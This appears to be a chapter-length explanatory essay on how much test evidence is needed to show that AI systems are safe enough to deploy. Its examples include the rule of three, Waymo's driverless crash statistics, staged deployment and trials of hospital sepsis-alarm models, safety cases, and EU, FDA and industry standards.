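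If a system fails at a rate $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. When this probability is below 5%, a flawless test would be a surprise, so evaluators rule that value of $p$ out. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, which gives

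$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the rule of three, n trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The mechanic's 300 checks therefore support an error rate below 1%, and 10,000 test images without an error support a rate below 0.03%. Supporting a rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. Even then, a system whose failure rate is exactly at the bound would pass about one such test in 20.

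If one failure occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the team needs about 474,000 trials instead of 300,000 for the same bound of one in 100,000. The 3 becomes 6.3 after two failures and 7.8 after three. A system has a good chance of passing without a failure only if its true failure rate is far below the bound. At a rate of one in 200,000, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 trials without a failure. For a 90% chance, its rate has to be about one in 2.8 million.

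Rates this low can still mean many failures in operation. A system that makes 5 million decisions a day would fail 1,500 times a day at a rate of 0.03%, and 50 times a day at one in 100,000. It would make 300,000 decisions, as many as the whole test, in about an hour and a half.

Only trials in which the failure could have happened count towards $n$. If 20 of the 10,000 test images show a pedestrian, a test with no errors supports a miss rate for pedestrians below about 14%, not below 0.03%.

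### How many miles without a death?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is no higher, its cars would have to drive

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-0.95)}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

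That is the most favourable case. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles without any would be enough to show that a fleet matches human drivers on those measures. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not use test-driving to demonstrate safety with respect to deaths before putting the cars on sale.

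The required distance depends heavily on how much safer the cars are than human drivers. By Kalra and Paddock's method, a fleet with 20% fewer deaths per mile would have to drive about 5 billion miles to show that it was safer at all. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths per mile could expect roughly one death in 435 million miles, and that record would be just enough to show that it was safer.

### What 271 million driverless miles can show

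The largest public record comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock had calculated. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same cities.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
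|---|---|---|
| With any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 |
| With an airbag deployment | about 437 | about 80 |
| With a serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |
| Deaths | about 3, at the national rate of 2013 | at least 1 |

*The first three rows are calculated from Waymo's percentages and differences.*

The third row is strong evidence, even though it is based on about three crashes. The factor for three failures is 7.8, so the highest plausible rate would produce about eight serious crashes over this distance, compared with 58 for human drivers. Chance can't explain that gap, though a badly chosen human benchmark could explain part of it.

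The last row does not support that conclusion. In September 2025 a motorcyclist hit a Waymo car from behind, fell and was killed by another car, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. With one death, the upper bound is about 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. The comparison is rough because the human rate is a national figure that includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

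The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since the same kinds of crash cause both. But a machine might have a rare type of failure that usually kills. Waymo says it counts deaths and serious injuries together because a technology that caused only deaths would look safe in a count of injuries alone.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body of American car insurers, independently studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, close to the 82% in Waymo's own data. They also had 68% fewer crashes of the kind usually reported to the police. That reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the cars had 4% more such crashes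 per mile than human drivers.

The two analyses are not fully independent, because the institute had to use the mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

### Correlated trials and changed software

The rule of three assumes independent trials. A camera that takes ten images a second collects 10,000 in less than 17 minutes. If the images come in runs of 100 that show the same scene, and the model gets each run either entirely right or entirely wrong, the test contains 100 trials instead of 10,000. The bound is then about 3%, a hundred times higher. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider independence only an approximation even for a system's separate decisions, because one decision can affect the next. (Errors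 that compound in closed-loop driving are an extreme case.)

The cars in a fleet run the same software, so they can also fail in several places for the same reason. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into the same construction zone on a California freeway.

After a software update, miles driven with earlier versions may not show how safe the new one is. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions, which is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect on safety but does not establish that the newest version is safe. For that, Waymo relies on separate checks before each release. Its cars drove about 51 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. If they had used one new version throughout and nobody had died, the upper bound on that version's death rate would be about 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate.

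### Changed routes

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, but the company began driving on freeways in 2025. It paused freeway trips in May 2026 over problems with construction sites. After it resumed them, three of its cars entered a construction zone, so whatever it had changed did not solve the problem. The next day, another car tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reported that the state then banned Waymo from its freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". The ban applies until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problems.

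Waymo also suspended freeway trips in other states and recalled its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. The recall documents list 11 incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). None caused a collision or an injury.

The ban is consistent with the figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. That figure excludes freeways, and even if it included them, these 11 incidents would have added no crashes to the count. A danger shows up in a crash count only after a car has hit something, but a regulator has good reason to act before then if driverless cars repeatedly enter areas where people are working.

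### Unequal reporting

Robotaxi companies have to report nearly all their crashes, while human drivers leave many unreported. According to IIHS, the police never hear about roughly half of human drivers' crashes and a third of those with injuries. Until a rule change in 2025, a driverless car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park counted as a crash. The institute's researchers judged that only 22% of 736 crashes involving various companies' automated cars were serious enough for a person to have reported them. Comparing all 736 with police statistics would therefore overstate the cars' crash rate more than fourfold.

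Waymo adjusts the human rate of injury crashes upward to account for the 32% that go unreported. Without that correction, Waymo's rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate, rather than 82% lower. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those rates are probably too low, which makes Waymo look worse by comparison.

A crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo points out that the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 instead of the 3.3 makes its cars look about 1.7 times as dangerous as they should.

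### Records that were not made for evaluation

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that such mistakes all happen because regulators collect data to monitor companies and others then use it to compare how safe the companies' systems are. California's disengagement reports, for example, recorded how often a test car's automation stopped driving or a person took over. One company might report few disengagements because its software is good, because it tests on empty roads or because its drivers are slow to intervene.

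Lin and colleagues describe four ways in which the data can fail to match the claim. The recorded event may not measure safety, as with disengagements. The number of miles may be missing, as in the federal crash reports. The roads may differ from those the claim is about. And the company that decides what to log may have an interest in the result. They want evaluators to state their assumptions about these points before comparing systems. They present an argument rather than new measurements, but Waymo's freeway incidents fit it well. Without a mileage figure, the eleven incidents can't show whether Waymo is worse than another company, but they were enough to reveal a fault that needed fixing.

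Even a complete record can lack necessary detail. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that either lets a car's planned action go ahead or intervenes. In one of their examples, it makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, intervening needlessly twice and missing a hazard twice. If the log recorded only "four failures", all four could be missed hazards, or none. By the same method as the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of missed hazards would be about 0.018% if all four were missed hazards and 0.006% if none were. Salako and Muhammad find that even cautious use of such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

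Failures are also hard to classify because a successful intervention can look unnecessary, as with the hospital alarm. Someone has to simulate what the car would have done without the intervention, and the answer depends on the simulation.

### Ways to need fewer trials

Importance sampling tests dangerous situations more often than they occur and then corrects for the difference. If situations $x$ occur on the road with probability $p(x)$ and the tester draws them with probability $q(x)$, then

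$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\mathbf{1}\{\text{failure in } x\}\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on one trip in 10,000. If a car handles 3,000 simulated cases of this without a failure, its failure rate in such cases is below 0.1%, so fewer than one trip in 10 million should end in this kind of failure. Showing the same with ordinary trips would take 30 million trips without such a failure.

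The saving depends on knowing how often pedestrians step out. If they step out on one trip in 1,000, the bound is ten times too low. The tester must also include every kind of situation in which the car can fail, because simulating pedestrians, however many, would not show what the car does when police hold back traffic on a freeway.

The cross-entropy method searches for dangerous situations automatically. It starts with random situations, keeps those in which the car came closest to crashing, and draws more like them in the next round. According to Salako and Muhammad, such methods typically need a validated simulation. If the simulated pedestrians are easier to see than real ones, the method will precisely estimate the failure rate in the simulation, which will differ from the rate on real roads.

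Developers can also test a fixed list of scenarios, which assumes that the list covers the important dangers. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids fatal human mistakes such as speeding. The test can't reveal software mistakes that people rarely make, because those don't appear in records of human crashes.

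Prior evidence can shorten a test as well. Suppose a system is either good, with one failure in 10 million trials, or bad, with one in 10,000. An assessor who considers both equally likely needs about 29,000 flawless trials before the probability that the system is bad falls to 5%. If experience with similar systems has made her 90% sure that it is good, she needs only about 7,500. But if those systems were less similar to this one than she thought, she will stop testing too early.

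Conservative Bayesian inference, the method that Salako and Muhammad extend, reduces the risk of choosing a convenient starting point. The assessor commits only to a few statements she can defend, such as that she is 90% sure the system meets its target. The method then calculates the lowest confidence consistent with those statements and the test results. Other researchers have extended it to carry evidence over from an old software version to a new one, assuming that the change was an improvement. Another extension supports gradual deployment, in which a small fleet gathers evidence for a larger one. This limits harm while confidence is low, provided the larger fleet drives under similar conditions.

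### Targets beyond the reach of testing

A common target for flight-critical systems in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody could verify such a rate for software by testing it. By the rule of three, the test would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 computers running continuously.

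Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They showed that if an assessor starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate $\lambda$, then after $t$ hours without a failure the probability of another $s$ hours without one is

$$\int_0^\infty t\,e^{-\lambda t}\,e^{-\lambda s}\,d\lambda = \frac{t}{t+s}.$$

After 1,000 flawless hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only one half. They also found that other evidence, such as a careful development process or a good record with earlier products, could not close so large a gap.

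Matching human drivers is a much easier target. At 25 mph, the death rate for human driving is about one per 3.7 million hours, about 270 times the airliner target. A large fleet can therefore approach the necessary mileage within a few years, but only by carrying passengers through real traffic.

Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of combining several programs that check each other. If a driving program fails once in 10,000 situations and a separate monitor misses one failure in 1,000, multiplying the two rates gives one undetected failure in 10 million situations. The multiplication is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the driving program fails than at other times. Fog could make both fail at once. To show that they fail together as rarely as calculated, testers would need about 30 million flawless trials of the combined system, which is the testing the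 shortcut was meant to avoid.

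## What evidence would justify letting a model act?

A hospital can't test an alarm for billions of hours before switching it on, but it can gather evidence in stages, letting the model do a little more each time and stopping if the results are bad.

| Stage | Errors it can reveal | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Offline test on local records | Poor ranking or calibration on local patients, too many alarms | Data that arrive late in live use |
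| Silent trial | Late or missing data, alarms that come after treatment has begun | Staff who ignore the alarm or trust it too much |
| Limited release with a fallback | Ignored alarms, extra work, confusion about who responds | Small changes in the death rate, rare failures |
| Trial of effects on patients | Treatment that doesn't help, or does harm | Rare harms, different results in other hospitals |
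| Continued monitoring | New kinds of patients, changed equipment, staff who lose interest | What would have happened without the alarm |

### Local records and a silent trial

The hospital first runs the model on its own past patients. It applies the threshold it plans to use in practice and includes only the scores from before staff began treatment. It then counts the misses and the alarms per day and calculates the net benefit.

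Many hospitals use predictive models without testing them on their own data. In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. The 61% figure may overstate how thoroughly hospitals test their models, because a hospital could truthfully say it had checked accuracy after calculating only an AUROC.

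Stored records can also make a model seem able to predict earlier than it can in practice. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 2 p.m. and the laboratory enters the result at 3.15 p.m., but the record lists it under the time of the draw. In an offline test, the model may use that result at 2 p.m., 75 minutes before anyone had it. A silent trial exposes the error because the model can use only what is in the record at each moment.

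The MetroHealth hospital system in Cleveland ran Epic's sepsis model silently for nine months, as Tarabichi (2021), in *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*, describes. This was before 2020, so it must have been version 1, the version that had an AUROC of 0.63 in Michigan. The hospital looked at patients with a suspected infection and counted an alarm as correct if the patient later died or spent three days in intensive care. At a threshold of 5, the model had a sensitivity of 89.5%, a specificity of 68.4% and a PPV of 27%. (The Michigan researchers tested the model on all hospital stays and used a different definition of a correct alarm, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.)

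The most useful result was that the alarm went off before the first dose of antibiotics 53.6% of the time, so the hospital knew it could speed up treatment for at most about half of these patients. It did not yet know whether anyone would respond to the alarm, or whether responding would help.

### Limited release with a fallback

In a limited release, staff in one department or hospital see the alarms but keep using the old way of finding sick patients. If nurses keep up their routine checks, a patient the model misses is no worse off than before. The hospital should decide in advance what would make it switch the alarms off, because people who have spent a year installing a system tend to find reasons to keep it.

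The American health system RWJBarnabas introduced Epic's Deterioration Index, which scores how likely a patient is to get worse, at one hospital and then at ten others. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%*, emergency teams attended 25.3% of high-risk patients' stays before the rollout and 37.5% afterwards. A silent trial could not have measured that increase, because it depends on how staff respond to the scores.

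Deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The 18% in the headline is the reduction in the odds of death, adjusted for how ill the patients were. This is encouraging, but other improvements in care can also reduce deaths after a rollout. By the rule of three, seeing no failures in the first few hundred patients does not rule out rare ones either.

Some models can also hand a case back to people. COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, labels a patient "indeterminate" if the patient's data differ too much from its training data (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*). The label is useful only if somebody then checks the patient.

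### The randomised trial in Cleveland

MetroHealth combined its limited release with a randomised trial, which Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) report in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*. From August to December 2019, the software showed the alarm for about half of the emergency patients, chosen by the last digit of an internal patient number. For the others, it recorded the alarm without showing it.

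When the software raised an alarm, a flag appeared on the department's patient board and a pharmacist got a message. The pharmacist read the patient's chart and talked to the doctor. If they suspected sepsis, the pharmacist sped up the blood tests, antibiotics and fluids, according to Cheney's *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis*.

| | Alarm hidden (313 patients) | Alarm shown (285 patients) | p-value |
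|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 3.0 hours | 2.3 hours | 0.039 |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, out of 28 | 22.5 | 24.1 | 0.011 |
| Deaths in hospital | 25 (8.0%) | 13 (4.6%) | 0.086 |

*The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the alarm had no effect.*

The same version of the Epic sepsis model that looked poor in Michigan seems to have helped patients in Cleveland, without an increase in antibiotic use. Tarabichi told Contagion (*Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, 2021) that the Michigan study measured how well the model performs, whereas his trial tested whether a physician does better with it.

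The trial cannot separate the model's contribution from the pharmacist's. The median time between a doctor's order and the first dose fell from 0.7 to 0.4 hours. The pharmacist probably caused at least that part of the improvement, because a pharmacist can fetch a drug faster once the doctor has ordered it, while a prediction no longer helps at that point. A third group, with a pharmacist but no model, would have shown how much the predictions added.

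The trial was also small and took place in a single department. Its results are compatible with anything from about seven fewer deaths per 100 patients with the alarm to slightly more. A trial would need about 800 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in mortality from 8.0% to 4.6%.

A trial in a Thai hospital had almost the opposite results. Its model had an AUROC of 0.93, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, but the median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes, compared with a drop of about 42 minutes in Cleveland. The share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%. AUROC doesn't measure how long patients wait without the model, and the Thai hospital was already treating them quickly, which left even an excellent model little room to shorten the wait.

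### COMPOSER, before and after

A hospital that can't randomise its patients can compare results before and after it switches a model on. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports such a comparison for the model COMPOSER at two emergency departments in San Diego. It compares 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 705 days before launch with 1,152 in the 145 days after. The alarms went to nurses, who each received fewer than two a month on average. The nurses answered in more than half of the cases that they would notify a doctor immediately.

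Boussina and colleagues report that deaths fell by 1.9 percentage points, which would mean 22 lives saved in five months. But the observed death rate fell only from 10.3% to 9.5%, and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The 1.9 points come from comparing 9.5% with 11.4%, the rate a statistical model predicted for those months without COMPOSER. A higher expected rate is plausible, because the months ran from December to April and sepsis may be deadlier in winter. Still, more than half the reported benefit depends on that prediction.

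The alarm may also have changed who counted as a sepsis patient. The departments recorded about 7.2 such patients a day before the launch and 7.9 after it. If the extra patients were mild cases that staff would previously have missed, and all of them survived, the death rate would have fallen from 10.3% to 9.3% without the alarm saving anyone. This explanation is less likely because the patients were about equally ill in both periods, judging by organ function and blood tests.

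Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group from the same months and did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as needless antibiotics. The fall in deaths was significant at only one of the two hospitals. Five months is also too short to tell whether nurses will keep responding once the alarm is no longer new.

### What the trials show together

Few studies measure a sepsis model's effect on patients. Only three of the 11 studies in the review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* did so.

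Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck (2025), in *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality*, combined seven randomised studies of sepsis alerts of any kind, covering 3,409 sepsis patients. The odds of death were 16% lower with alerts, but the confidence interval runs from 40% lower to 18% higher. Patients got antibiotics about five minutes (0.08 hours) earlier on average, which could also be chance. Ein Alshaeba and colleagues conclude that there is not enough evidence to recommend screening for sepsis.

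*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a review that also includes non-randomised studies, found that the risk of death was 19% lower with alerts (interval 9% to 29% lower). The two reviews have similar best estimates and differ mainly in how certain those estimates are. The second review's extra precision is less informative than it seems if the before-and-after studies share a bias, such as a general improvement in sepsis care over the years.

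The randomised studies are also too small to settle the question. Detecting a fall in deaths from 11.4% to 9.5%, the effect Boussina and colleagues report, would take about 4,000 sepsis patients per group. All seven studies together had fewer than that. A finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that sepsis alerts don't save lives.

A much larger trial, SCREEN, covered 60,055 admissions to wards in five Saudi hospitals between 2019 and 2021. Its alert used a simple rule instead of a learned model, going off when a patient had at least two of three signs based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. Every ward began with hidden alerts, and the researchers randomly chose when each ward would start to show them. According to Critical Care Reviews, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts after statistical adjustment, although the raw death rates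 were 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without.

Some adjustment was clearly necessary because the wards switched from hidden to visible alerts as the pandemic progressed, and 11.8% of patients in the visible-alert group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the hidden-alert group. But the benefit appeared only after adjustment, so a slightly different statistical model might give a different answer. More patients in the visible-alert group also started dialysis or caught *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on, and these differences remained after adjustment. An evaluation limited to patients with sepsis could miss such harms.

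### Monitoring after the launch

When a trial ends and every patient gets the alarm, the hospital no longer has a comparison group, so it will find it harder to tell whether the alarm still helps. It can keep up the kinds of reviews done during Tarabichi's project, where the team reviewed its data every two weeks and doctors examined some charts without knowing which group the patient was in.

How quickly monitoring can detect an error depends on how soon the true outcome is known. The National Academies point out that a self-driving car can check its predictions of where pedestrians will walk within seconds, so its developers can correct the predicted probabilities while the car is in use. For a sepsis alarm, the outcome takes hours or days to become known, and treatment may have changed it.

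The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich wants an "outer loop" around the model, Frueh reports, in which software detects inputs unlike anything in the training data, people collect more examples of them, and the developers retrain and retest the model. A hospital should run the retrained model silently again before relying on it. The hospital can skip some of the earlier work if retraining changes few of the alarms, but even one more month of data may alter thousands of them.

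### Can better metrics close the gap?

Many of the failures of performance scores are due to the particular score used, so an obvious remedy is to choose a better one. For example, an offline test of Epic's first sepsis model that used only the model's predictions from before staff had responded to the illness would have revealed its weakness without putting patients at risk. Similarly, offline driving tests predicted crashes better once they included images taken away from the expert's path.

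Developers can also recalculate metrics overnight after every update, whereas the Cleveland project took two years. If every change had to wait for a trial, hospitals would keep using old models after better ones were available.

The National Academies propose going further in this direction. They want public data sets that divide a task into scenarios and state how much harm a failure would do in each. If scenario $s$ occurs with probability $P(s)$, the model fails in it at a rate $r_s$, and a failure does harm $h_s$, the requirement is

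$$\sum_s P(s)\,r_s\,h_s \le \tau \quad \text{for every plausible } P,$$

where $\tau$ is the highest tolerable risk. Suppose a pedestrian detector fails in 0.01% of encounters on clear days and 1% on rainy nights, with equal harm. If rainy nights make up 1% of encounters, it fails in about 0.02% of all encounters. In a city where they make up 10%, it fails in about 0.11%. With a limit of 0.05%, the detector is acceptable in the first city but not in the second. The requirement would reject it as a detector for both.

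This is a much better test than average accuracy, but somebody still has to list the scenarios. The sum also treats the failure rate and the harm as known, although both depend on the rest of the system. Uber's one-second braking pause made missing a pedestrian more dangerous without changing the detector. In Cleveland, part of the benefit came from a pharmacist, and data on past patients could not have shown what she would do.

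### Building a safety case

Many safety engineers therefore want a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use under stated conditions. The argument covers the hazards, the limits of use and what happens when something fails. A hospital's safety case for a sepsis alarm might include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Limit or fallback |
|---|---|---|
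| The alarm comes early enough to help | Silent trial: how often it precedes the first antibiotic | Adults in the emergency department only |
| Somebody responds in time | Limited release: minutes from alarm to bedside | A senior nurse gets the message when no pharmacist is on duty |
| Needless treatment stays rare | Randomised trial: antibiotic use and later infections in both groups | The hospital raises the threshold or switches the alarm off |
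| A breakdown leaves patients no worse off than before | A drill with the alarm switched off | Nurses keep up their routine checks |

A model's sensitivity and PPV would support the first and third claims but not the second. A hospital with an excellent model could still have a serious gap there if no pharmacist works at night.

The National Academies' 2025 report traces the disagreement partly to different habits. Frueh quotes the committee's chair, George Pappas, as saying that machine learning researchers may be happy with 95% or 97% accuracy, while engineers of safety-critical systems want an error rate of $10^{-9}$. A model that is 97% accurate has an error rate 30 million times that. Current methods cannot close this gap by improving the model alone, so engineers add guardrails and backups. For example, a car can slow down and take more pictures when its detector is uncertain.

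Pappas also says that safety engineers restrict where a system may operate, while machine learning researchers try to build models that work everywhere. The restriction makes sense because a model that does well in one setting may do badly in a slightly different one. The National Academies describe a racing drone whose controller, trained by trial and error, beat a Swiss champion by half a second. After small changes to the track, human champions beat it easily.

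Machine learning researchers usually start with data that somebody has already collected, whereas safety engineers first specify what the data must cover. The National Academies want a new engineering discipline that combines the two approaches, but they don't claim that safety engineering already has the answers. Some mathematical methods can prove that a network's answer won't change when an image is altered slightly. These methods mostly work on small networks and simple data sets, and their proofs don't cover larger alterations, such as those caused by a change in the weather.

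A safety case can miss hazards because the people who write it choose which ones to include. Uber's designers made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and they could have left the same hazard out of a safety case. A long document can also make a weak argument look thorough. An outside assessor helps, particularly one who is free to look for missing hazards as well as check the listed ones.

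How much a safety case adds depends on what the system does. If a model only sorts a queue that a doctor will finish reading the same day, good local scores at the right threshold may be nearly all the evidence the hospital needs. A car that brakes and steers by itself changes its own inputs and may have nobody ready to correct it. Metrics are a necessary part of the safety case for such a system but can't replace it.

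### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, but sets no minimum score. Developers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics they used, and they must limit harmful feedback loops in systems that keep learning in use. The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as lifts.

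The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many that contain AI. Under its December 2024 guidance on models that change after approval, a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what risks each one brings. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends planning how to monitor a device's performance in use.

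UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. After launch, the company must keep measuring whether the assumptions in the safety case hold. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI in road vehicles published in December 2024, calls for developers to derive a model's requirements from the safety requirements of the whole vehicle, specify the data the model needs, and argue from evidence that the model meets its requirements. Neither document sets a pass mark, so the company and its assessor have to decide how much risk is acceptable.
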